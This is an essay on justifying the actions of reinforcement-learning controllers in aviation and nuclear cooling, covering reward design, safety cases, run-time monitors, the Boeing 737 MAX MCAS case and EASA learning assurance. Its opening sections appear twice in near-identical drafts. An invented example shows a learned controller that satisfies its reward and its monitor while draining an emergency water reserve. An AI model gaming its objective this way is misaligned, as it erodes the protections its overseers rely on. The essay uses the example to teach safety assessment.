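# Justifying the Actions of Learned Controllers in Autonomous Aircraft and Nuclear Cooling Systems

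## What it means for a controller's action to be justified

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of building a controller by trial and error. Engineers let a program act, score the results, and adjust the program until it scores well, rather than writing a rule for every situation. The method suits machines that are hard to describe exactly, and some controllers built this way are already in use. According to *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers in commercial, non-nuclear cooling systems used 9 to 13 per cent less energy than conventional controllers.

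Learned controllers are harder to introduce in aviation and nuclear power. Both fields require a written case that a system is safe before anyone may operate it, and the people who write and review those cases are used to software in which someone designed each branch for a stated reason.

Software may fly an aircraft in part, as when an autopilot holds altitude while a pilot watches, or wholly, as in an autonomous drone. The controller reads airspeed, altitude and the angle of the nose and wings, then moves the control surfaces or changes the thrust. A reactor's cooling system carries heat away from the core. It must keep doing this after the reactor shuts down, because the products of fission continue to decay and give off heat. Neither system can simply stop when its controller has a problem, since the aircraft must still land and the core must still be cooled.

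### How a learned controller comes to act

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues study how to cool a submarine's reactor after it loses a coolant pump. The usual response is to drop the control rods and shut the reactor down, which is safe for the reactor but causes difficulties for the submarine. An alternative is to run at reduced power on natural circulation, in which water keeps moving around the loop without the pump because hot water rises and cooled water sinks. The flow then depends on how far the vessel tilts, and a change of angle can raise the temperature past its limit.

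Researchers at the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce simulated a simplified loop with two legs. Each leg has a heat exchanger, which removes heat, and four heaters, which stand in for the reactor. The learning controller, or *agent*, must switch the heaters so that the loop delivers as much power as possible without overheating.

At each moment the agent receives the *state*, here seven numbers: the angle of the loop, and the current and two previous temperatures in each leg. It answers with an *action*, a setting of on or off for each of the eight heaters, which makes 256 possible combinations. Then it receives a *reward*:

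$$r_t = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } T_t < T_{\text{limit}} \\ n_t - c & \text{if } T_t \ge T_{\text{limit}} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of heaters that are on, $T_t$ is the temperature, and $c$ is a fixed penalty for reaching or passing the limit. The penalty is a price and not a prohibition. If $c$ were 5, running all eight heaters above the limit would earn 3 points, exactly as much as running three heaters below it. Nor does the agent try to maximise each reward separately. It maximises the expected value of a discounted sum,

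$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. An action can therefore be worth taking for the sake of what it makes possible several steps later.

Training produces a *policy*, a rule that turns a state into an action. It is a function $\pi: S \to \mathrm{Dist}(A)$, which assigns to each state in $S$ a probability for every action in $A$. Montana and colleagues used a randomly initialized neural network for the policy. In each episode, they ran the simulated loop and recorded the states, actions and rewards. A second network learned to predict how much reward would follow from each state. The algorithm then made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than predicted, while limiting how much the policy could change in one round. In simulation, the finished policy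 kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and angles, and it switched heaters off when the experimenters tilted the loop or weakened a heat exchanger.

They trained in a simulator because an agent that learns by trial will try bad actions, and some of those would damage a real plant. The drawback is a simulation gap, the difference between the simulator and the real system.

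A controller can also keep training after it enters service. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, mostly sets this option aside because someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible. A safety case therefore usually covers a policy that stops changing before anyone relies on it.

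Even a fixed policy is hard to interpret. A conventional controller for this loop might contain an instruction to switch off two heaters when a leg passes 337 kelvin, a threshold that an engineer chose and documented the reason for. The learned policy contains no such instruction. Its network multiplies the seven inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats these steps until it produces a probability for each action. Training set all the weights together, and no single weight represents "leg 2 is getting hot". An engineer can print every weight and reproduce the arithmetic exactly without finding a reason for the action. An inspector could always be told that the action was expected to bring more reward, but that explanation applies to every action the agent takes, including the bad ones, so it gives no information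 about the particular action.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes this opacity as an obstacle to justifying specific decisions. The second half of Adelard's complaint seems to me more awkward for a safety engineer.

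## What it means for a controller's action to be justified

Reinforcement learning (RL) builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers let a program act, score the results, and adjust the program until it scores well, rather than writing a rule for every situation. The method suits machines that are hard to describe exactly. According to *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers in non-nuclear commercial cooling systems have cut energy use by 9 to 13 per cent compared with conventional controllers.

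Learned controllers are harder to introduce in aviation and nuclear power. Both fields require a written case that a system is safe before anyone may operate it, and the people who write and review those cases are used to software in which a designer chose each branch for stated reasons.

Software may control an aircraft partly, as when an autopilot holds altitude while a pilot watches, or fully, as in an autonomous drone. The controller reads airspeed, altitude and the angle of the nose and wings, then moves the control surfaces or changes the thrust. A reactor's cooling system must carry heat away from the core for as long as the fuel produces it. The fuel still produces heat after the reactor shuts down, because the products of fission continue to decay. Neither system can simply stop when its controller has a problem, because the aircraft still has to land and the core still needs cooling.

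### How a learned controller comes to act

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, describes a simple cooling problem. The loss of a coolant pump can force a submarine's reactor to shut down, which keeps the reactor safe but deprives the submarine of its power. The reactor can instead run at reduced power on natural circulation, in which rising hot water and sinking cooled water keep the loop moving without the pump. The flow then depends on the vessel's tilt, and a change of angle can push the temperature past its limit.

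Researchers at the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce simulated a simplified loop with two legs. Each leg has a heat exchanger, which removes heat, and four heaters, which stand in for the reactor. The learning controller, or *agent*, has to switch the heaters so that the loop delivers as much power as possible without overheating.

At each moment the agent receives the *state*, here seven numbers: the angle of the loop, and the current and two previous temperatures in each leg. It answers with an *action*, a setting of on or off for each of the eight heaters, which makes 256 possible combinations. Then it receives a *reward*:

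$$r_t = \begin{cases} n_t & \text{if } T_t < T_{\text{limit}} \\ n_t - c & \text{if } T_t \ge T_{\text{limit}} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of heaters that are on, $T_t$ is the temperature, and $c$ is a fixed penalty for reaching or passing the limit. The penalty is a price, and an agent can find a price worth paying. If $c$ were 5, running all eight heaters above the limit would earn 3 points, exactly as much as running three heaters below it. Nor does the agent maximise each reward separately. It maximises the expected value of a discounted sum,

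$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. An action can therefore be worth taking for the sake of what it makes possible several steps later.

Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule for choosing an action in each state. Formally, it is a function $\pi: S \to \mathrm{Dist}(A)$, which assigns to each state in $S$ a probability for every action in $A$. Montana and colleagues used a neural network for the policy and initialized it randomly. They ran the simulated loop for an episode and recorded the states, actions and rewards. A second network learned to predict how much reward would follow from each state. The algorithm then increased the probability of actions that had led to more reward than predicted, while limiting how much the policy could change in each round.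 They repeated this for each new episode. In simulation, the trained policy kept the temperature below the limit from a range of starting temperatures and angles, and it switched heaters off when the experimenters tilted the loop or weakened a heat exchanger.

The agent was trained in a simulator because an agent that learns by trial will try bad actions, some of which would damage a real plant. The drawback is a simulation gap, meaning the simulator differs from the real system.

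A controller can also keep training after it enters service. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, mostly sets that option aside on the ground that someone would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is usually impossible. Safety cases are usually considered for policies that stop changing before anyone relies on them.

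Even a fixed policy is hard to interpret. A conventional controller for this loop might contain an instruction to switch off two heaters when a leg passes 337 kelvin. An engineer chose that number, and a document records why. The learned policy has no such instruction. Its network multiplies the seven inputs by a long list of numbers, called weights, adds the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats the process until it produces a probability for each action. Training adjusted all the weights together, and no single weight represents "leg 2 is getting hot". An engineer can print every weight and repeat the calculation exactly without finding a reason for the action. The engineer can always say that the action was expected to earn more reward, but that is true of every action the agent takes, including the bad ones, so an inspector learns nothing from it about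 the action in question.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) names this opacity as an obstacle to justifying specific decisions. Adelard adds that AI applications generally lack a specification of the behaviour their designers expect. A reward scores outcomes but does not specify which heaters should be on at 336 kelvin and thirty degrees of tilt, so a reviewer has nothing to compare the policy's choice with.

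### Hazard, risk and the safety case

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses a gas canister to explain three terms from safety engineering. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the high-pressure gas. An *accident* is the harm that results when the hazard is not controlled well enough, here a violent rupture. *Risk* combines how likely the accident is with how severe it would be. A stronger canister lowers the risk, and a relief valve that opens before the canister ruptures lowers it further, but the gas remains just as hazardous.

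The same paper points out that an incorrect decision is not always unsafe. If the policy in the submarine loop switches off a heater for no good reason, the vessel loses a little power and nobody is harmed. Justifying an action on safety grounds means showing that it was acceptable, which is much weaker than showing that it was the best one available.

A *safety case* is the document, usually a hierarchy of documents, that makes this argument for a system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, expects a safety case to connect claims to evidence through arguments. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for its inspectors, defines a claim as an assertion that can be shown to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier in normal operation and anticipated faults. The argument is the reasoning that connects the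 claim to the evidence, and the evidence is the set of facts that support it, such as calculations, test results and operating experience.

One claim about a learned cooling controller might be that none of its commands can raise the coolant above 340 kelvin. The argument might be that a separate device cuts the heaters at 338 kelvin whatever the controller commands, and that the coolant cannot warm by two more kelvin once the heaters are off. The evidence would be test records for the device and a thermal calculation for the cooling loop. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on what the controller has learned, but it leaves open whether the controller behaves sensibly below 338 kelvin.

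### Three senses of "justified"

A controller's action can be called justified in three senses, and it can satisfy one and fail another. An action is *justified in advance* if it belongs to a class that the safety case has already shown to be acceptable. It is *checked at run time* if something tests it against safety conditions before the machine carries it out, as in runtime assurance, where a trusted monitor can block or replace the commands of a less trusted controller. It is *explained afterwards* if someone can reconstruct the reasons for it from records or from an analysis of the policy.

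Suppose the safety case for a drone shows that any pitch change of up to two degrees is harmless in level cruise between two stated speeds. If the policy raises the nose by 1.4 degrees in those conditions, the action is justified in advance because it falls within the approved class. This justification holds even if nobody ever works out why the policy produced a change of 1.4 degrees rather than none.

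Later the drone enters an icing cloud, a condition its safety case does not cover. The monitor checks each command for height above the ground and distance from other aircraft, and a gentle descent passes both checks. But ice changes how a wing behaves, and no analysis has shown that a gentle descent is acceptable when this drone's wing has ice on it. The descent has therefore passed its run-time checks without being justified in advance.

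The submarine loop provides a real example of an action that people can explain but should not approve. Montana and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, to 6,000 recorded decisions so that people could understand the policy's behaviour. The tree reproduced up to 97 per cent of the decisions. It also showed that the policy would switch on every heater when one leg was far hotter than the other. The researchers explained that the physics of the simulated loop prevents such differences, so the agent never encountered them and was never penalised for responding this way. They call the behaviour undesirable, but arguably not a concern while the physics rules it out. If a real loop ever reached that state, perhaps because of a blocked pipe, their explanation would not justify allowing the action.

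### What "within a broader safety plan" adds

This section has so far judged each action on its own, but a controller's actions have to be judged together. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) states that correctness in a reactor depends on the physical consequences of actions over time. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to label a single state-action pair as safe, and that analysts should look at sequences of steps. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle may spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo, so the danger depends on the total time spent there rather than on any particular step.

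A safety plan contains many such totals, and some of them concern equipment that the controller was never meant to manage. In an invented plant, the reactor has shut down, and pumps circulate water past the core to remove the remaining heat. A tank beside the loop holds 300 tonnes of cold water. The plan reserves 240 tonnes in case the pumps fail. At 30 tonnes an hour, that provides eight hours of cooling, which gives a crew time to bring in portable pumps. The other 60 tonnes are for replacing water lost through small leaks, and the controller can open the tank's valve for that purpose. The controller's reward depends only on how far the temperature rises above its limit and how much electricity the pumps use.

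During training, the agent learns to cool the loop by briefly opening the valve, which lets in two tonnes of cold water from the tank and pushes two tonnes of warm water out to a drain. This uses less electricity than running a second pump. During a spell of hot weather, the agent opens the valve often. The coolant stays within its limits, but after 30 openings the tank is down to 240 tonnes. After 90, it holds 120 tonnes, enough for four hours instead of eight.

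Each opening, judged on its own, can be justified in all three senses. The safety case allowed two-tonne openings, which were meant for leaks. The monitor compares the temperature with its limit and detects no violation. The log shows a warm loop before each opening and a cooler one after it, which is enough to explain the action. The openings also cause no harm as long as the pumps keep running, so the plant builds up a clean operating record while it loses the protection it would need in an emergency. An aircraft controller could do the same with fuel by repeatedly choosing a slightly faster cruise until it has burned the reserve for reaching another airport.

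An action is justified within a broader safety plan only if it also leaves intact the protections on which the plan relies. In the example the missing condition is easy to write. After $k$ openings the tank holds $300 - 2k$ tonnes, and the plan needs

$$300 - 2k \ge 240, \quad \text{so} \quad k \le 30.$$

When the monitor's conditions include the tank level, it blocks the 31st opening of the valve, even though the valve movement is identical to the first. But someone had to know to include that condition, and that knowledge comes from the plan, not from the controller or its reward. Tank level is also easy to measure. Wear on a standby pump, or the attention of a crew that has stopped expecting trouble, would be much harder to turn into a condition that a monitor can test.

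Nuclear regulators already deal with this kind of failure in ordinary equipment. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls for backup heat transport where the safety analysis requires it, including the ability to replace lost coolant. It also calls for control over any decision to take a safety system's function out of service. The invented controller has taken such a function partly out of service without anyone deciding that it should. These principles are still a draft. ONR (2026) opened a consultation on them in July and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year.

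### Where the demand comes from

The demand that every action be justifiable combines several practices and is not itself a regulation. These practices are the hazard analysis behind a safety case, run-time monitoring, and the records and explanations that investigators want after an incident.

The most relevant official texts discuss justification for a whole installation or system, and none of the passages cited here requires a justification for every action a controller takes. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a safety case as justifying nuclear safety "during each lifecycle stage of an installation", such as design, operation or decommissioning. The new passage on AI in ONR's guide covers using AI to produce the safety case, for example in drafting or analysis. In a 2026 paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) argues that AI-based systems need evidence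 in proportion to their effect on safety and operations, including evidence on explainability and human oversight.

That answer covers only those passages. The American aviation and nuclear regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency write their own rules, and European aviation rules are still being developed. In late 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes this as the first of two proposals, with the second planned for 2026. British nuclear regulation is at an earlier stage. In March, a route map commissioned by ONR (2026) was still outlining "suggested core elements" of a framework for assessing AI.

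Requiring a separate justification for every action would hold a learned controller to a standard that no autopilot meets. An autopilot may adjust the controls many times a second, and engineers justify the control law that generates the adjustments, the limits on its output and the protection systems that back it up, rather than each adjustment. A neural-network policy is harder to justify this way because a reviewer has only the weights to examine, whereas an autopilot's control law is short enough to read and analyse.

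## How aviation ties an automated function to a safety assessment

Aviation engineers justify an automated function through a series of linked documents. They list what the function does, assess how severe the effects of each failure could be, and limit how often each failure may happen. They then write requirements strict enough to meet those limits, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. An inspector can then trace a puzzling line of code back to the hazard that led someone to write it.

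The legal basis for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the American airworthiness rules, which has a European counterpart with the same number. Manufacturers normally comply by following three industry documents: ARP4754B for the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761A for safety assessment methods, and DO-178C for software.

Authorities normally approve a small drone for a particular operation, based on a risk assessment, rather than certifying its type (*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, 2026). In Europe the accepted assessment method is SORA, and its result determines how much evidence the design and the operation need.

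### From a failure to a probability

Automatic pitch trim is a useful example to follow through the chain. An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, sets the balance between nose-up and nose-down. Moving it means the pilot or autopilot does not have to hold a constant force on the controls. An automatic trim function moves the stabiliser without a command from the pilot.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask what would happen if the function stopped, acted when it should not, or acted wrongly. If automatic trim stops and a warning light comes on, the pilots have the slight extra work of trimming by hand. If the stabiliser runs nose-down and the crew cannot stop it, the aircraft may crash. One function can therefore have failures in several severity classes, and its design must meet the standard for the most severe.

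| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B |
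| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these limits in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B (2024), along with the reasoning behind the strictest. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures accounted for about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the total among them:

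$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The 100 is a round guess, so the limit is also rough. The limit is too small to check by waiting for failures in service, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts.

### From the probability to a design

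Suppose that in an invented trim system one computer commands the motor. A separate monitor cuts the motor's power if the stabiliser moves without a valid command. A runaway then needs two faults, a false command and a dead monitor. False commands occur at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, and the monitor dies at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. Nobody notices a dead monitor until the next scheduled check, so with checks every $T$ hours it stays dead for $T/2$ hours on average. The limit for a catastrophic failure then requires

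$$10^{-6} \times \left(10^{-5} \times \frac{T}{2}\right) \le 10^{-9}, \quad \text{so} \quad T \le 200 \text{ hours}.$$

The maintenance manual must therefore require mechanics to test the monitor every 200 hours, and the calculation documents the reason. The multiplication is valid only if the two faults are independent. If the computer and the monitor read the same sensor, one bad reading can defeat both. Section 25.1309 separately forbids any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

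This arithmetic does not apply to software, because a programming mistake has no failure rate. A wrong sign in the trim code is present in every copy from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. Aviation addresses such mistakes with the development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developers must work. DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The level indicates confidence in the development process and does not measure how many mistakes remain.

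ARP4754B lets engineers take some credit for independence here too. If a catastrophe would need mistakes in two independently developed parts, they may develop one part to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. This allows a less trusted learned controller to work beside a more trusted monitor.

### From a requirement to a line of code

In the invented system, the safety assessment requires the monitor to stop an uncommanded movement within half a second. The software team turns this into a requirement a programmer can implement. The monitor must read the stabiliser's position every 20 milliseconds and cut the power if it has moved more than 0.1 degrees over ten readings without a command. The programmer then writes a decision with two conditions, "moved more than 0.1 degrees" and "no command present". Each step includes a reference to the one above it.

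The testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. Level C software needs tests that run every statement, and level B needs tests that take every decision both ways. At level A the testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the monitor:

- The stabiliser moves and there is no command, so the power goes off.
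- The stabiliser stays still and there is no command, so the power stays on.
- The stabiliser moves in response to a command, so the power stays on.

If tests written from the requirements never reach some piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. Measuring coverage is therefore a way to find unintended functions, and it works because each branch of hand-written code corresponds to a designer's decision.

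Extensive testing can still fall short of what certification requires. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* describes a server that lets language models command drones but refuses dangerous instructions. It reports 937 tests of single functions, 116 tests against simulated autopilots and 29 attack cases. In 62 simulated trials a model ordered the drone outside its permitted area, and the server refused every time. Yet the paper lists what a certification programme would add: requirements broken down level by level with each test traced to one, a standard safety assessment, coverage measurements, independent verification at the higher levels, and validation outside a netted cage. More tests of the same kind would not supply these items, which concern how the tests relate to hazards.

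### An automatic trim function that the assessment missed

The safety assessment of an automatic trim function on the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong near the top of the chain. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise when the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser nose-down in those conditions. False sensor readings activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

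The final report on the aircraft by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes how the design changed. Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight, where a given stabiliser movement has less effect, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the load-factor condition. MCAS then depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

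Even the 2.5-degree limit applied only to a single activation. If a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds, then moved the stabiliser again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. Each movement stayed within the limit, but the total could keep growing, much as the invented cooling controller drained its tank two tonnes at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered the automatic trim more than 20 times before they lost control.

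Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, this classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement, pull back on the column and trim against it. If necessary, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which cuts power to the trim motor. Boeing's pilots tried the failure in a simulator, but the engineers reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. In the accidents, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, so the simulator pilots faced a much clearer problem than the airline crews did.

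The assumed reaction time was also optimistic. The House Committee found that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees before a pilot who needed ten seconds reacted.

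Indonesia's accident investigators (2019) concluded that relying on a single sensor had seemed acceptable because of the mistaken assumptions about crews and an incomplete review of the other alerts. On those assumptions, the design met the certification requirements. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the design would have broken the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

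The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents describing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors and activated only once for each high-angle event, and pilots could always overcome it with the control column alone.

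MCAS was ordinary, readable code that did what its requirements specified. A reviewer could have traced every line to those requirements and still approved a dangerous function, because the requirements were based on a wrong judgement about how pilots would respond. The safety assessment of a learned controller will depend on similar judgements, but the function's behaviour will be harder to describe.

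### Where a learned policy breaks the chain

Suppose engineers replace the invented trim computer's program with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the chain is unchanged. A nose-down runaway is still catastrophic, the same probability limit applies, and the monitor still needs its check every 200 hours. The engineers can also still write requirements for the policy as a whole, such as a maximum rate of movement, and test it against them.

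The process breaks down at the next level, where a software team would normally divide those requirements into pieces that a programmer can implement. A small policy might take seven inputs, including airspeed, angle of attack and flap setting, and pass them through two layers of 64 units to produce a single trim command. It would contain 4,737 adjustable numbers. As with the submarine loop's policy, training sets them all together, so nobody can match any one of them to the requirement about flaps. EASA likewise writes, in its paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, as developers do for conventional systems.

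Code coverage loses its value for a related reason. The program that runs the policy is a short loop that multiplies, adds, and replaces any negative result with zero. Testers could report full coverage after one test, because a single input will run every statement and almost certainly take both branches of the only decision, with some units coming out positive and others negative.

That test says almost nothing about the other inputs. Each unit in the first layer divides the possible inputs in two, according to whether its result is positive or negative. With 64 units and seven inputs, the number of separate regions this can create is at most

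$$\sum_{i=0}^{7} \binom{64}{i} = 704{,}494{,}193,$$

and the second layer can divide each of them further. The policy applies a different linear formula in each final region. Anyone could reverse the sign of one weight, and the source code and the coverage result would stay the same while the aircraft trimmed the wrong way somewhere in its speed range.

Conventional flight software also stores some of its behaviour in data, such as tables of how strongly to respond at each airspeed. But an engineer can read one entry in such a table, state what it does and test it. The difficulty with the policy is therefore that its numbers have no separate meanings to which anyone could attach a requirement, not that its behaviour is stored in numbers rather than code.

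### Europe's replacement for the missing links

EASA has been developing learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. Engineers cannot justify each weight, so they justify the process that produced the weights and the conditions in which the trained model may operate.

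Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds phases for training the model and verifying what it has learned, which turns the V into a W. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the objectives call for measurable bounds on how well the model generalises to unseen inputs, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, the declared set of conditions for which the developers built the model. The paper adds that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify correctness over a very large input space.

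The declared domain has to provide much of the assurance that traceability used to provide. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot show which requirement led to a trim command can at least show that the command came in conditions the developers had declared and examined. This assurance is weaker because a reviewer can compare a command with a traced requirement, whereas the domain shows only that the aircraft was in conditions the model should be able to handle.

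Reinforcement learning makes the substitute harder to apply. When developers train a model on labelled photographs of runways, a reviewer can inspect the photographs and check the labels, but a trim policy has no set of correct answers to check. Its training data come from a simulator and depend on the policy's own actions. For example, a policy that avoids stalls early in training will gather little experience of them later. A reviewer would have to judge the simulator, the starting conditions and the reward, and then find out which situations the policy encountered during training.

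EASA's first proposed regulations do not yet address this problem. The agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without labels. An extension to reinforcement learning is to follow. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or act under their oversight, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2.

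A learned trim function on an airliner would therefore fall outside the proposal because of how it learned, even with two pilots watching. A drone that flies itself without supervision would fall outside it for a second reason, since EASA classifies operation with little or no real-time human intervention as Level 3.

The rulemaking is still some way from finished. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. Ryan described the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, as a future step. EASA's terms of reference for the whole task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper from 2024. EASA limited that issue to machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and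 listed ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges its guidelines address.

### What Issue 03 adds

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning to the agency's framework. It also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge, and Level 3 "advanced automation". EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and planned to consolidate the text afterwards. A concept paper shows applicants what the agency is likely to ask for, but is not binding.

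According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 widens learning assurance so that developers must show the quality of their training scenarios as well as their data. Simulator scenarios play roughly the same role for a reinforcement learning agent as photographs do for an image classifier. Developers must also show that the model can handle situations that were not in its training.

Issue 03 divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability gives the person using the system the right amount of information at the right moment. Development explainability gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a deeper technical account. For example, an investigator with months to work may want a list of all 4,737 weights, but that list would not help a pilot whose aircraft has just trimmed nose-down and who needs to know within a second or two whether to intervene.

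At Level 3A a person supervises from a distance and can step in when the system raises an alert, and at Level 3B no human takes part. For such systems Issue 03 introduces "delegated oversight", in which a separate technical system imitates a watchful human. The safety argument then no longer depends on how quickly a pilot reacts, but the developers have to write down what a watchful pilot would have noticed, and the MCAS assessment shows how easily engineers can get that wrong.

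*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes a proposal under which EASA might reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a board within the agency would decide each case. One source of evidence would be "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights to gather data.

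If the system only monitors during those operations, they suit an advisory tool better than a learned controller. A trim policy running in shadow mode can record the command it would have given, but the aircraft follows the real controller's commands. The record therefore doesn't show the speed and attitude that the policy's command would have produced ten seconds later, or what the policy would have done next. An error that builds up over several commands could go undetected through thousands of hours of shadow flying.

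### Industry standards and the American position

Developers need an accepted method for showing what EASA's objectives require. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, and SAE International, which publishes the ARP documents, began work in 2019. It first wrote a review of the existing standards, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). Since then it has been drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

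The standard's target date has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave it as 31 December 2025. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. An applicant who wants to certify a learned controller today has no finished counterpart to DO-178C.

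The FAA has made less progress than EASA towards specific objectives. Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, sets out principles and planned work but creates no certification requirements. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before entering service from AI that keeps learning in operation, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research that ended in September 2024, describes great potential in autonomous flight control but continuing uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

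### A proposal to grade reinforcement learning by criticality and autonomy

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), researchers at Delft University of Technology, did not wait for regulators before proposing requirements specifically for reinforcement learning in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. They grade each application from D to A according to the harm it could cause and how much authority it has. The letters resemble aviation's development assurance levels, but they also reflect whether the software advises a person or acts alone. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

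| Level | Evidence about a neural-network policy | Training environment | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (minor) | Examples of successful decisions | A declaration that it fairly represents real operation | A map from common states to actions, with no forbidden actions |
| C (major) | Examples that fairly cover expected operations | Proof of a good degree of similarity | Analysis of action sequences as well |
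| B (hazardous) | Use only in state-action combinations already tested | Tests of the main uncertainties and disturbances | No moves into temporarily bad states |
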